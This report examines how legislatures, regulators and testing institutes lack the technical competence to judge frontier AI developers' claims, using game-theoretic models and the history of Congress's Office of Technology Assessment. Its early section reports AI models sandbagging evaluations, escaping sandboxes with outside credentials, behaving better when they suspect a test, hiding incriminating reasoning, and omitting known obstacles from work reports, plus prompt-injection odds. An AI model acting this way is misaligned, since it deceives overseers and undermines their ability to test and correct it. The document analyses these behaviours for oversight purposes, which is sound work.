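# Technical Competence Gaps in Legislatures and Regulators Overseeing Frontier AI

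## What public bodies have to judge about advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them, which are programs that let a model act on a computer over many steps. A small number of companies, known as developers, train these models and release new ones frequently. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Nobody outside the companies can download these models, so users and officials reach them through the developer's own service. Much of what outsiders know about the dangers comes from the system card, a report the developer publishes with a model to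 describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

Three kinds of public body have to judge advanced AI systems. Legislatures write the rules. Some have employed specialists in technology assessment, the neutral study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, as the US Congress did through its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1972 to 1995. Regulators enforce the rules. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Government institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Two examples are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Such institutes usually depend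 on pre-deployment access, a developer's permission to test a model before release, and usually cannot compel anyone to grant it or to act on the results.

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical side of this work into informing policy priorities, turning them into workable rules and enforcing compliance, and argues that governments need technical staff for all three. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) describes the necessary expertise as sitting almost entirely inside the companies that regulators oversee. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. It can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator's decisions toward its own interests. The technical competence gap is narrower than either of these. It is the difference between what a public body must judge about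 an AI system and what its own staff can judge without relying on the developer.

### Five technical questions

Public bodies have to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers define these thresholds in their own safety policies and tie extra safeguards to them. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel biological or chemical weapons. To assess Mythos 5.2 against it, Anthropic had people attempt research tasks with the model. In a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged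 that the model had not crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what higher number would have changed it.

Developers can also change the wording of a threshold, and an official who reads only whether a model crossed it will miss the change. Anthropic once narrowed its novel-weapons threshold from significantly helping threat actors to functionally substituting for scarce human expertise, and described the change in the system card as a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi called the new version strictly harder to cross.

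Public bodies have to judge whether a test would have detected a danger that was there, and the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't settle this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline at one risk level and a small gain at the next, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. He suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. This is conjecture, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

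Public bodies have to judge whether a safeguard works. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that average resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. That figure describes a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19 per cent, and one with 1,000 tries would do so about 88 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn and developers close accounts. Still, officials should ask how many tries an attacker gets, because that now matters as much as the score.

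Public bodies have to judge whether an incident was an isolated fault. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and evaluation. Such controls address the test environment, but finding out whether a model is inclined to escape takes repeated trials. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment). Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. A rate of 39 per cent is too high to be an isolated fault. The fall to 3.1 per cent is harder to interpret,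 because Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

Public bodies have to judge whether a legal definition fits the systems it is meant to cover. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to be high-impact, and faces extra duties, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That count is the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model under two levels of safeguards. It also leaves out what happens after training. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent under one that let it keep its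 own reasoning from move to move. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model at all, so a regulator had to rely on the developer to notify it.

### One claim and three levels of competence

The GPT-6 Astra card reports, as one of its main findings, that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison comes from a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A public official might need to understand this claim, criticise it or repeat the test behind it. Each of these requires much more than the one before, and the times and the cost given below are rough estimates.

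| Level | Skills | Access | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Careful reading, basic vocabulary of AI testing | The public system card | None | Hours |
| Criticise | Statistics, knowledge of how models and monitors fail | Flag counts, severity definitions, sample transcripts | A laptop | Days to weeks |
| Repeat | Engineers who can run agents at scale, trained reviewers | Both models, the tasks, the flagging system | About $1 million of model use | Months |

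Understanding the claim means being able to restate it without exaggerating it. The claim is about flags, which are not the same as harms. It compares two models but does not establish how often either one misbehaves. The tasks came from inside OpenAI, so the result may not hold in a hospital or a bank, or for a user who is trying to provoke bad behaviour. A legislator with no technical training could understand this much in an afternoon with a good adviser.

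A critic has to consider rival explanations, the simplest of which is chance, and needs the number of flags to assess it. Suppose Sol had drawn 40 flags and Astra 20. If flags are independent events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's would run from about 0.29 to 0.86, which is compatible with either a modest improvement or a very large one. With 4,000 flags for Sol and 2,000 for Astra, the interval would narrow to between 0.47 and 0.53.

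A less obvious explanation for part of the drop is that misbehaviour had become harder to see. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's internal monitoring reads that reasoning, and the flags in the simulation may have depended on it too. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. To weigh these possibilities, an official would want the flagging system's error rates for each model, which only OpenAI can supply.

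Outsiders can make this kind of criticism, but they often rely on evidence gathered by others. For example, thezvi disputed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for accelerating AI research. He relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent testing organisation, that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He would have had little evidence without METR's access, and he acknowledged that the estimate referred to a different internal model.

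Repetition depends partly on money. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $40 per million of output. It puts this 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra, which implies that the earlier model cost $10 and $50. If each task uses a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output, one task costs $12.50 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, and 54,000 tasks cost $675,000. The comparison run on Sol adds $351,000 at the launch prices of $5 and $30 given in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. Discounts for repeated input would lower the total, and longer tasks would raise it.

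Machine time is less of an obstacle to testing than human review. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. At that pace, 54,000 tasks would take 36,000 hours, or a day and a half with 1,000 copies running at once. One person reading 500 flagged transcripts at 20 minutes each would need about a month.

The tasks are the hardest thing to get, since they belong to OpenAI and presumably contain its private code. An institute without them could test a similar claim with its own tasks. That may be more informative for a public body, but it would not repeat the original test. OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can help improve AI present the same obstacle. According to thezvi, one uses code and logs from OpenAI's failed experiments, and another runs on an OpenAI chip.

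### Knowledge, access, authority and will

The worked example combines a lack of knowledge, meaning the ability to judge a technical claim, with a lack of access to the models, data and records relevant to that claim. A public body may also lack authority, meaning the legal power to demand information or forbid an action, or the will to use the powers it has. It can have any one of these four without the others.

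UK AISI had the knowledge and access to test the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, but the release decision was Anthropic's. A regulator can also have access without knowledge. Von Knebel warns of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only selected information, and the regulator cannot tell. Others may have authority but no good way to use it. The AI Act requires developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to evaluate them, but Reuel and colleagues found it unclear how anyone could do so comprehensively and reliably.

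A government's willingness to act can have effects even when nobody invokes a legal power. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. It is unclear whether the request rested on sound technical judgement; thezvi guessed that the White House had misunderstood which models were worrying. Greater technical knowledge would not determine how a government chooses to regulate AI. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes of the company Norm Ai want agencies to hire more technologists partly so that the agencies grow comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI. Other advocates of the same hiring hope for stricter enforcement.

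These distinctions bear on proposals to put corrigible AI, meaning AI built to accept correction, redirection and shutdown by its overseers, under public control. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines such a system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Its overseers would have access, authority and obedience, but would have to supply the knowledge themselves. If they cannot tell a sound course from a dangerous one, the system will carry out their mistaken instructions. Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, argues that a corrigible AI should help its overseers stay informed about its behaviour and correct their own errors, so they need not start out as experts. But they would then depend on the AI's account of itself, much as regulators now depend on the developer's, and that account may be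 incomplete. According to thezvi, OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Public overseers would therefore still need people who can criticise the AI's reports, and a way to check them that does not rely on the AI.

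## Formal models of an overseer who knows less than the company

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled decisions in which the person with the power to decide depends on someone else for information. They usually use the examples of boards and managers, or buyers and salesmen, but a regulator reading a system card is in much the same position. The models show how much such a regulator can learn from a party with a stake in the decision, though each has at least one assumption that fits frontier AI poorly.

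### Legal power and real control

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes a project. The principal can stand for a regulator and the agent for a developer that wants to release an AI model. Each puts effort into learning what the possible projects would bring. The regulator succeeds with probability E and the developer with probability e. An informed regulator picks the project it likes best. An uninformed regulator could refuse the developer's proposal, but it approves because it expects the proposal to be better than nothing and cannot identify an alternative.

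The regulator's expected benefit is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of its own effort. B is the value to the regulator of its preferred project, and α is the average share of that value it gets from the developer's preferred project. Suppose α is 0.6, the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of knowing enough to decide (E = 0.2), and the developer has a 90 per cent chance (e = 0.9). The regulator then makes the decision in 20 per cent of cases, the developer's choice prevails in 72 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 8 per cent because neither knows enough. Before the cost of effort, the regulator gets an average of 63 per cent of B, although it has the legal power to overrule the developer every time. Overload and urgent deadlines make this worse by lowering E.

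Raising E also has drawbacks. A developer that expects the regulator to overrule it has less reason to investigate and may stop helping the regulator. Aghion and Tirole work out when an agent would share information that makes the principal's own inquiries easier. If the principal holds the right to decide, the agent shares only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of its benefit that the agent keeps when the principal gets its way. With e at 0.9, a developer would help only if the regulator's choice left it more than 90 per cent as well off as its own choice would. An agent that holds the right to decide always gains from a better-informed principal, as long as sharing is no burden. This may be one reason why Anthropic, which kept the release decision, let UK AISI test the model underlying Mythos 5.2.

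The model's assumption about ignorance fits AI worst. In the model, an agent that knows nothing says so and recommends doing nothing, because a bad project would hurt it too. A developer that does not know whether its AI model is safe may still profit from releasing it, while other people bear much of the harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that harms the principal but that the agent knows, without investigating, will benefit the agent. An agent with the right to decide may then investigate less. Their remedy is to rule the project out in advance or, if the harm becomes apparent only later, to give the principal a veto. For AI, the equivalent would be a ban on releasing untested models or a power to withdraw them.

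### A report that the regulator cannot check

The uninformed regulators in that model only approve or refuse, but real ones also read what the developer tells them and discount it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information an informed party can convey when it can say anything without penalty and the other party cannot check it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

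Suppose a model's true safety, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). The developer knows θ. The regulator forms an estimate, a, and acts on it. The regulator's loss is (a − θ)². The developer's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants the estimate to exceed the truth by b, which is 0.1 in this example.

An exact report cannot be credible. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a true safety of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the developer would report 0.7, and so on. A vague report can be credible, because the only lie available is a large one. Suppose the developer says only whether θ is below or above some cutoff t. The regulator's best estimate is then the middle of the range, t/2 for "below" and (1 + t)/2 for "above". For both messages to be honest, a developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent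 between them, so the estimate it wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between the two:

t + b = (2t + 1)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b = 0.3.

The developer can therefore credibly report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the regulator acts on 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65. Developers below the cutoff prefer 0.15 and those above it prefer 0.65, so neither group has a reason to lie. The regulator's expected squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without a report, it would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

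No finer report is possible at this level of bias. In an MIT lecture on cheap talk, Wolitzky (*Lecture 4*, 2024) derives a rule for the cutoffs that makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.4 longer here. Three intervals would therefore need a scale more than 1.2 long. Because intervals get longer up the scale, good news is vaguer than bad news, and "above 0.3" covers 70 per cent of the scale. When b is 0.25 or more, not even two intervals fit, so the report conveys nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

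### Running a test or deferring to the developer

If the regulator has an in-house test that shows only which half of the scale θ lies in, its expected squared error is 0.5²/12, or about 0.021. That is lower than the error from relying only on the report of a developer that knows θ exactly. Using both reduces the error further, to about 0.015, because the developer also knows what the test showed and can credibly add whether θ lies in the lowest tenth of that half.

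The table gives the regulator's expected squared error at different levels of bias. In the last column, the regulator lets the developer set the estimate, which may exceed 1.

| Bias (b) | Developer's report alone | In-house test alone | Developer sets the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.063 |

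The last column complicates the case for regulators doing their own testing. At b = 0.1, deferring to the developer beats combining the test with the report, because a small, constant exaggeration does less damage than the information lost when the regulator second-guesses the developer. The test alone beats deference only when b is above about 0.14. The case for in-house testing therefore depends on how biased developers are, and the best available guide is the bias measured in company reports from other industries.

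Deimen and Szalay (2017) give a reason for an overseer to keep the decision even when the expert's bias is modest. In their model, the expert chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves its own interests, but one who has to persuade the overseer knows that the overseer will discount advice based on such information. In the cases the paper identifies, such an expert gathers information that is equally useful to both, and the overseer does better by taking advice than by handing over the decision.

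A noisy test can leave a decision-maker worse off than no test at all. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) gives a case in which the truth is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants the estimate to be a third too high. With no test, the expert can credibly reveal whether the truth is 0, and the decision-maker's expected squared error is about 0.042. If the decision-maker has a private test that identifies the truth 70 per cent of the time, an expert who sees 0 can exaggerate more safely, because the test will probably pull the estimate back towards the truth. The expert's reports then lose all credibility, and the decision-maker must rely on the test alone, which raises the error to about 0.071. However, Moreno de Barreda also describes a model by Lai in which the decision-maker learns only whether the truth is above or below a cutoff.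 The expert again reveals less, but the decision-maker always gains on average. The in-house test in the worked example is closer to Lai's model.

All these figures assume that the expert knows the truth exactly, which is the model's least plausible assumption for frontier AI. OpenAI presumably did not expect its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a model that can sandbag undetected can mislead its developer as well as the regulator. Suppose the developer's own tests show only which half of the scale the truth lies in. A developer with a bad result wants an estimate of 0.35, which is much closer to the honest 0.25 than to 0.75, so it tells the truth. The regulator's error is then 0.021, lower than with a developer that knows everything. Pei (2015) reaches a related result in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, where a sender that must spend resources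 to learn passes on everything it has learned. In that situation, the missing information is what nobody has gathered. A public institute would therefore add little by repeating the developer's tests and would do better to run different ones.

The loss function is also a poor fit. It treats underestimating a model's danger as no worse than overestimating it by the same amount, and most regulators would disagree.

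### Claims that the regulator can check

Developers can make some of their claims verifiable, for instance by giving an outside tester access to the model. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models an interested party, such as a regulated firm, that can withhold data but cannot misreport it. Suppose every developer has a score on a test that the regulator knows about, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody disclosed, the regulator would assume each developer scored 0.5, so developers with higher scores would disclose. The regulator would then assume an average of 0.25 for those who stayed silent, and everyone above that would disclose too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by disclosing. A sceptical regulator therefore learns every score, whatever the developer's bias.

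This works only if the regulator can detect withholding. Milgrom writes that the listener must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a listener who can absorb only k of N pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the informed party shows the k most favourable. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the regulator has time for five. The five best will average about 0.86, while all 20 average 0.5. A regulator who knows there were 20 tests can correct for this, because the other 15 scores must lie below the lowest one it saw, but a regulator who believes there were only five will take 0.86 as the average of all the tests.

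Competition between companies does not reliably make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, and that competition is generally not enough for one who is neither, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Rival developers might expose flaws in each other's models, but they probably share an interest in light regulation, and the groups that oppose light regulation rarely have the data.

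Most statements in a system card fall somewhere between fully verifiable claims and pure cheap talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle case, where a sender can lie but incurs a penalty for it. Fines for false statements would move a developer's claims closer to the verifiable end if someone could catch the lie.

Milgrom's result assumes that the regulator knows what a complete disclosure would contain, which is its least realistic assumption for frontier AI. OpenAI built one of its tests from its own failed experiments, and an outsider could hardly have known to ask for the result. Silence about such a test could mean that the result was bad or that the test was never run. Milgrom suggested modelling an unknown number of data points but did not pursue the idea. If a law listed the required tests and made developers log every run, regulators could again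 treat silence as evidence of a bad result, but someone in government would have to know enough to write the list.

### Complexity, volume and capture

*The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (McCarty 2017) adds a legislature, which decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm has most of the knowledge about the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. McCarty finds that as policy becomes more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm wants. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use that work against it. An AI developer might hesitate to build a better test for dangerous capabilities if a regulator would then make passing it a condition of release.

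UK AISI runs its own evaluations, and outside researchers can probe any model that the public can use, so the assumption that the agency can learn only from the firm is too pessimistic for AI. The assumption is more accurate for training data, internal deployments and unreleased models.

The results of McCarty's model resemble regulatory capture, even though nobody in it takes a bribe or changes sides. Engstrom (2013) contrasts two explanations of capture. In the classic account, a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than a public whose losses are spread thinly. In newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, an industry can lead regulators to think as it does. Moss and Carpenter argue that capture is a matter of degree, and that the old view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators is increasingly hard to reconcile with the evidence.

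Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that companies can capture an agency through the sheer volume of information they submit, even when its officials are determined to resist. US agencies that write rules must by law consider all the input they receive, and there is no limit on its length, as there is for briefs in appeal courts. Companies can afford to keep sending comments, technical memoranda and petitions. As the file grows, public interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, so nobody is left to point out which material matters. The agency is left with a one-sided record and the threat of lawsuits only from the companies. According to Wagner, this can happen even if the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

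Full disclosure could have the same effect on an AI regulator. If OpenAI gave the regulator a transcript of each of the 54,000 tasks in its Codex simulation, reading them at 20 minutes each would take 18,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. The regulator would still depend on OpenAI to say which transcripts to read.

Wagner's theory depends on an agency's duty to consider everything it receives. Government testing institutes have no such duty when they evaluate a model, and they are more likely to receive too little information than too much. The theory would apply more directly to a US agency writing binding rules for AI, because developers could file unlimited comments and the agency would have to consider them all.

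## The US Congress with and without its Office of Technology Assessment

Congress relied on experts with a stake in its decisions long before it had to judge AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took technical advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Others worried more about the executive branch. Representative Chuck Mosher said during the 1972 House debate that its experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes how the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created OTA to give Congress early indications of a technology's likely good and bad effects. Over about two decades OTA produced some 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

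### How OTA worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties in each chamber, governed OTA. The board appointed the director, who sat on it without a vote. Committee chairs could request an assessment, either for themselves or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start an assessment, and so could the director after consulting the board.

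The Act required executive departments to give OTA the information it asked for and let the board issue subpoenas by majority vote. It also barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so OTA could criticise other people's tests but not repeat them. That limit would matter to any successor judging AI models.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, its last full year. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 from fiscal 1985, and the agency hired contractors for subjects where a permanent specialist would have cost too much.

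In *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) counted 15 stages in a full OTA assessment. Staff consulted committees, drafted a proposal and took it to the board. A small project team then convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, which usually met three times. Contractors did much of the work, and as many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review the draft. The team chose which criticisms to accept, but the director and the board received a memo summarising the main criticisms and OTA's replies. The process took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average. The finished report compared policy options without recommending any of them.

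The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026) gives an example of OTA's work for Congress. In 1980 Congress considered a bill requiring manufacturers to put chemical markers, called taggants, in explosives to help police trace bombs. Police forces and manufacturers gave conflicting evidence. OTA found that taggants could help investigators but raised real concerns about safety and cost, and it set out the options. Congress dropped the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but it did not have to rely on them for the technical facts. The article argues for reviving OTA, and its cases were chosen to support that argument. Still, this case shows that closing a competence gap does not necessarily change the decision.

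### An assessment of missile defence

OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, put the process under much more strain. In 1983 OTA hired Ashton Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became US defence secretary, to study weapons that would destroy missiles with beams fired from space. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the chance of such a defence succeeding too remote to guide public expectations or national policy.

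OTA published the study as a background paper, which did not need the board's approval. The study also cost $29,700, which was $300 below the threshold for board approval of spending. Senator Larry Pressler released the paper the day before a hearing and told reporters that it left little or no hope for beam weapons. Several commentators took the paper for OTA's official verdict.

The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, alleging numerous errors. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review it, and they told him to stand by it. The Heritage Foundation replied that all three were unsympathetic to strategic defence. Warner's complaint about procedure is persuasive because OTA released a paper on such a contested subject without the usual checks. His technical case is weaker because it draws partly on a team from the SDI office, whose programme was at stake.

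A later study went through far more scrutiny. Congress ordered it in an appropriations act for fiscal 1986, asking whether SDI was feasible, whether it could survive an attack and whether anyone could write the software. The resulting report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), lists an advisory panel of 18, including executives from Hughes Aircraft, Honeywell and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from three national weapons laboratories, and five university professors. One of the professors was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. The SDI office's chief scientist attended as an observer. OTA also held workshops on software and possible Soviet responses, and dozens of contractors, laboratories and military offices supplied information.

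OTA sent Congress a classified report at the end of August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over a public version. That version came out in May 1988 without its last three chapters, which covered ways to defeat or attack the system. OTA protested that the material contained nothing new to an adversary and that withholding it stifled public debate. Congress had access to the whole analysis, while outside critics had only a summary of the most important part.

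The public version credited defence scientists with impressive achievements. It concluded that, on optimistic assumptions, the first phase of the system might destroy anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of attacking Soviet warheads. Nuclear anti-satellite weapons would severely threaten that phase, although OTA recorded the SDI office's view that protective measures could counter them. The software would be hard to make dependable because nobody could test it realistically. OTA also reported that the SDI office and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had comparable systems in space.

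The press covered the findings on vulnerability and software. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the software might fail in its first and only use. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's SDI work "pernicious and distorted". Any effect on votes is hard to isolate, because Congress had been giving SDI much less money than a presidential commission thought necessary even to establish feasibility.

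OTA's influence is easier to trace in a less divisive case. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to investigate leaks. OTA advised that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably show whether lying caused it. According to The New Republic, Congress imposed a temporary moratorium and drew on the same findings a few years later when it restricted polygraph testing by private employers.

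### The case against OTA

Supporters and detractors both complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform. OTA's defenders pointed out that its staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while studies were under way. Some reports stayed useful for years. Members cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction at a hearing after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

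Slow assessments would be more damaging in frontier AI. An 18-month assessment of the models released in November 2026 would appear in May 2028 at the earliest. A study of that length could still help with questions that change more slowly, such as which tests a law should require or who should be liable for an agent's actions.

The main argument for closing OTA in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that closed OTA, said that CRS and GAO (Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office) could do the same job. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on OTA's board, added that 58 per cent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 per cent at GAO.

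After OTA closed, GAO had to develop the capacity for technology assessment over many years, and it published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. This mostly supports Inouye and Grassley, because if other bodies had already been doing OTA's work, its closure should have left little to rebuild. But the low output isn't conclusive, since it could also mean that Congress wanted few assessments.

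Accusations of bias predated SDI. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that OTA's studies followed the concerns of Senator Edward Kennedy, a prominent Democrat on its board. Warner reported that board meetings averaged less than an hour and that the board usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation, so the board's even party split may have ensured less scrutiny than it appeared to. Yet the Heritage Foundation, in the same 1984 paper, judged OTA's quality controls to be as careful as those of its sister agencies. A 1993 study by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

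In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA was cautious because it relied on neutrality to survive. An expert who works for a president serves one person and can advance through loyalty. OTA served many committees and both parties, any of which might have power over its budget after the next election, so it had good reason to set out options and leave the choice to members.

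Such an agency can be neutral only up to a point. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that choosing which effects to study already involves value judgements, and that OTA's apparent objectivity concealed them. OTA also could not stay clear of the political dispute over missile defence. It could decline to say whether the country should build SDI, but it could not answer Congress's question without saying whether the system was likely to work, and one party's president had staked his reputation on it. An office that assessed AI developers' safety claims would face the same problem whenever a party had taken a side on them.

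### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995, promising to shrink the government, and OTA closed on 29 September that year. Some Republicans tried to save its functions. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to CRS, which would have cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and eliminated 50 of 190 jobs. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed a transfer because it thought one would substantially harm CRS, and no transfer became law. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA is still authorized by law.

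People who were there disagree about why OTA was closed, and Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at the office, has given two explanations. In 1995 he wrote that OTA was small and "got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to downsize. Thirty years later he told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that it got into trouble partly because of its highly visible work on missile defence.

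The budget explanation has some outside support. In the same year, Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises agencies on their procedures and had no part in the SDI dispute. The missile defence explanation has to account for the seven years between the report and the closure, and for Republicans such as Grassley and Houghton who defended OTA. Both explanations may be true, since resentment could have determined which small agency was cut first once the leadership wanted cuts.

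The change of party control, the budget drive and the old grievances all came together, so their effects cannot be separated from this one closure. There is also no way to measure how much worse Congress legislated afterwards, because there is no record of the same Congress with OTA still open. The closure does show that a balanced board and a good reputation in both parties are not enough to guarantee an expert agency's survival. The strategy Bimber described may have kept OTA open for two decades, but it also left the office with many mild supporters and few members who would give up something else to keep it.

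### What replaced it

Congress first turned to the National Academies, the private scientific bodies it charters to advise the government. It usually requested about 22 studies from them per two-year Congress. That number rose to 59 in 1997–98 and returned to its earlier level by 2001–02. The Academies were no quicker than OTA. A study took 18 months on average, and arranging the contract often took another six to nine months.

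In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot assessment. GAO studied the use of biometrics, such as fingerprint recognition, at US borders, took advice from 35 outside experts, and published its report in November 2002. The House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre in fiscal 2005, and Congress gave no instructions on the subject for several years.

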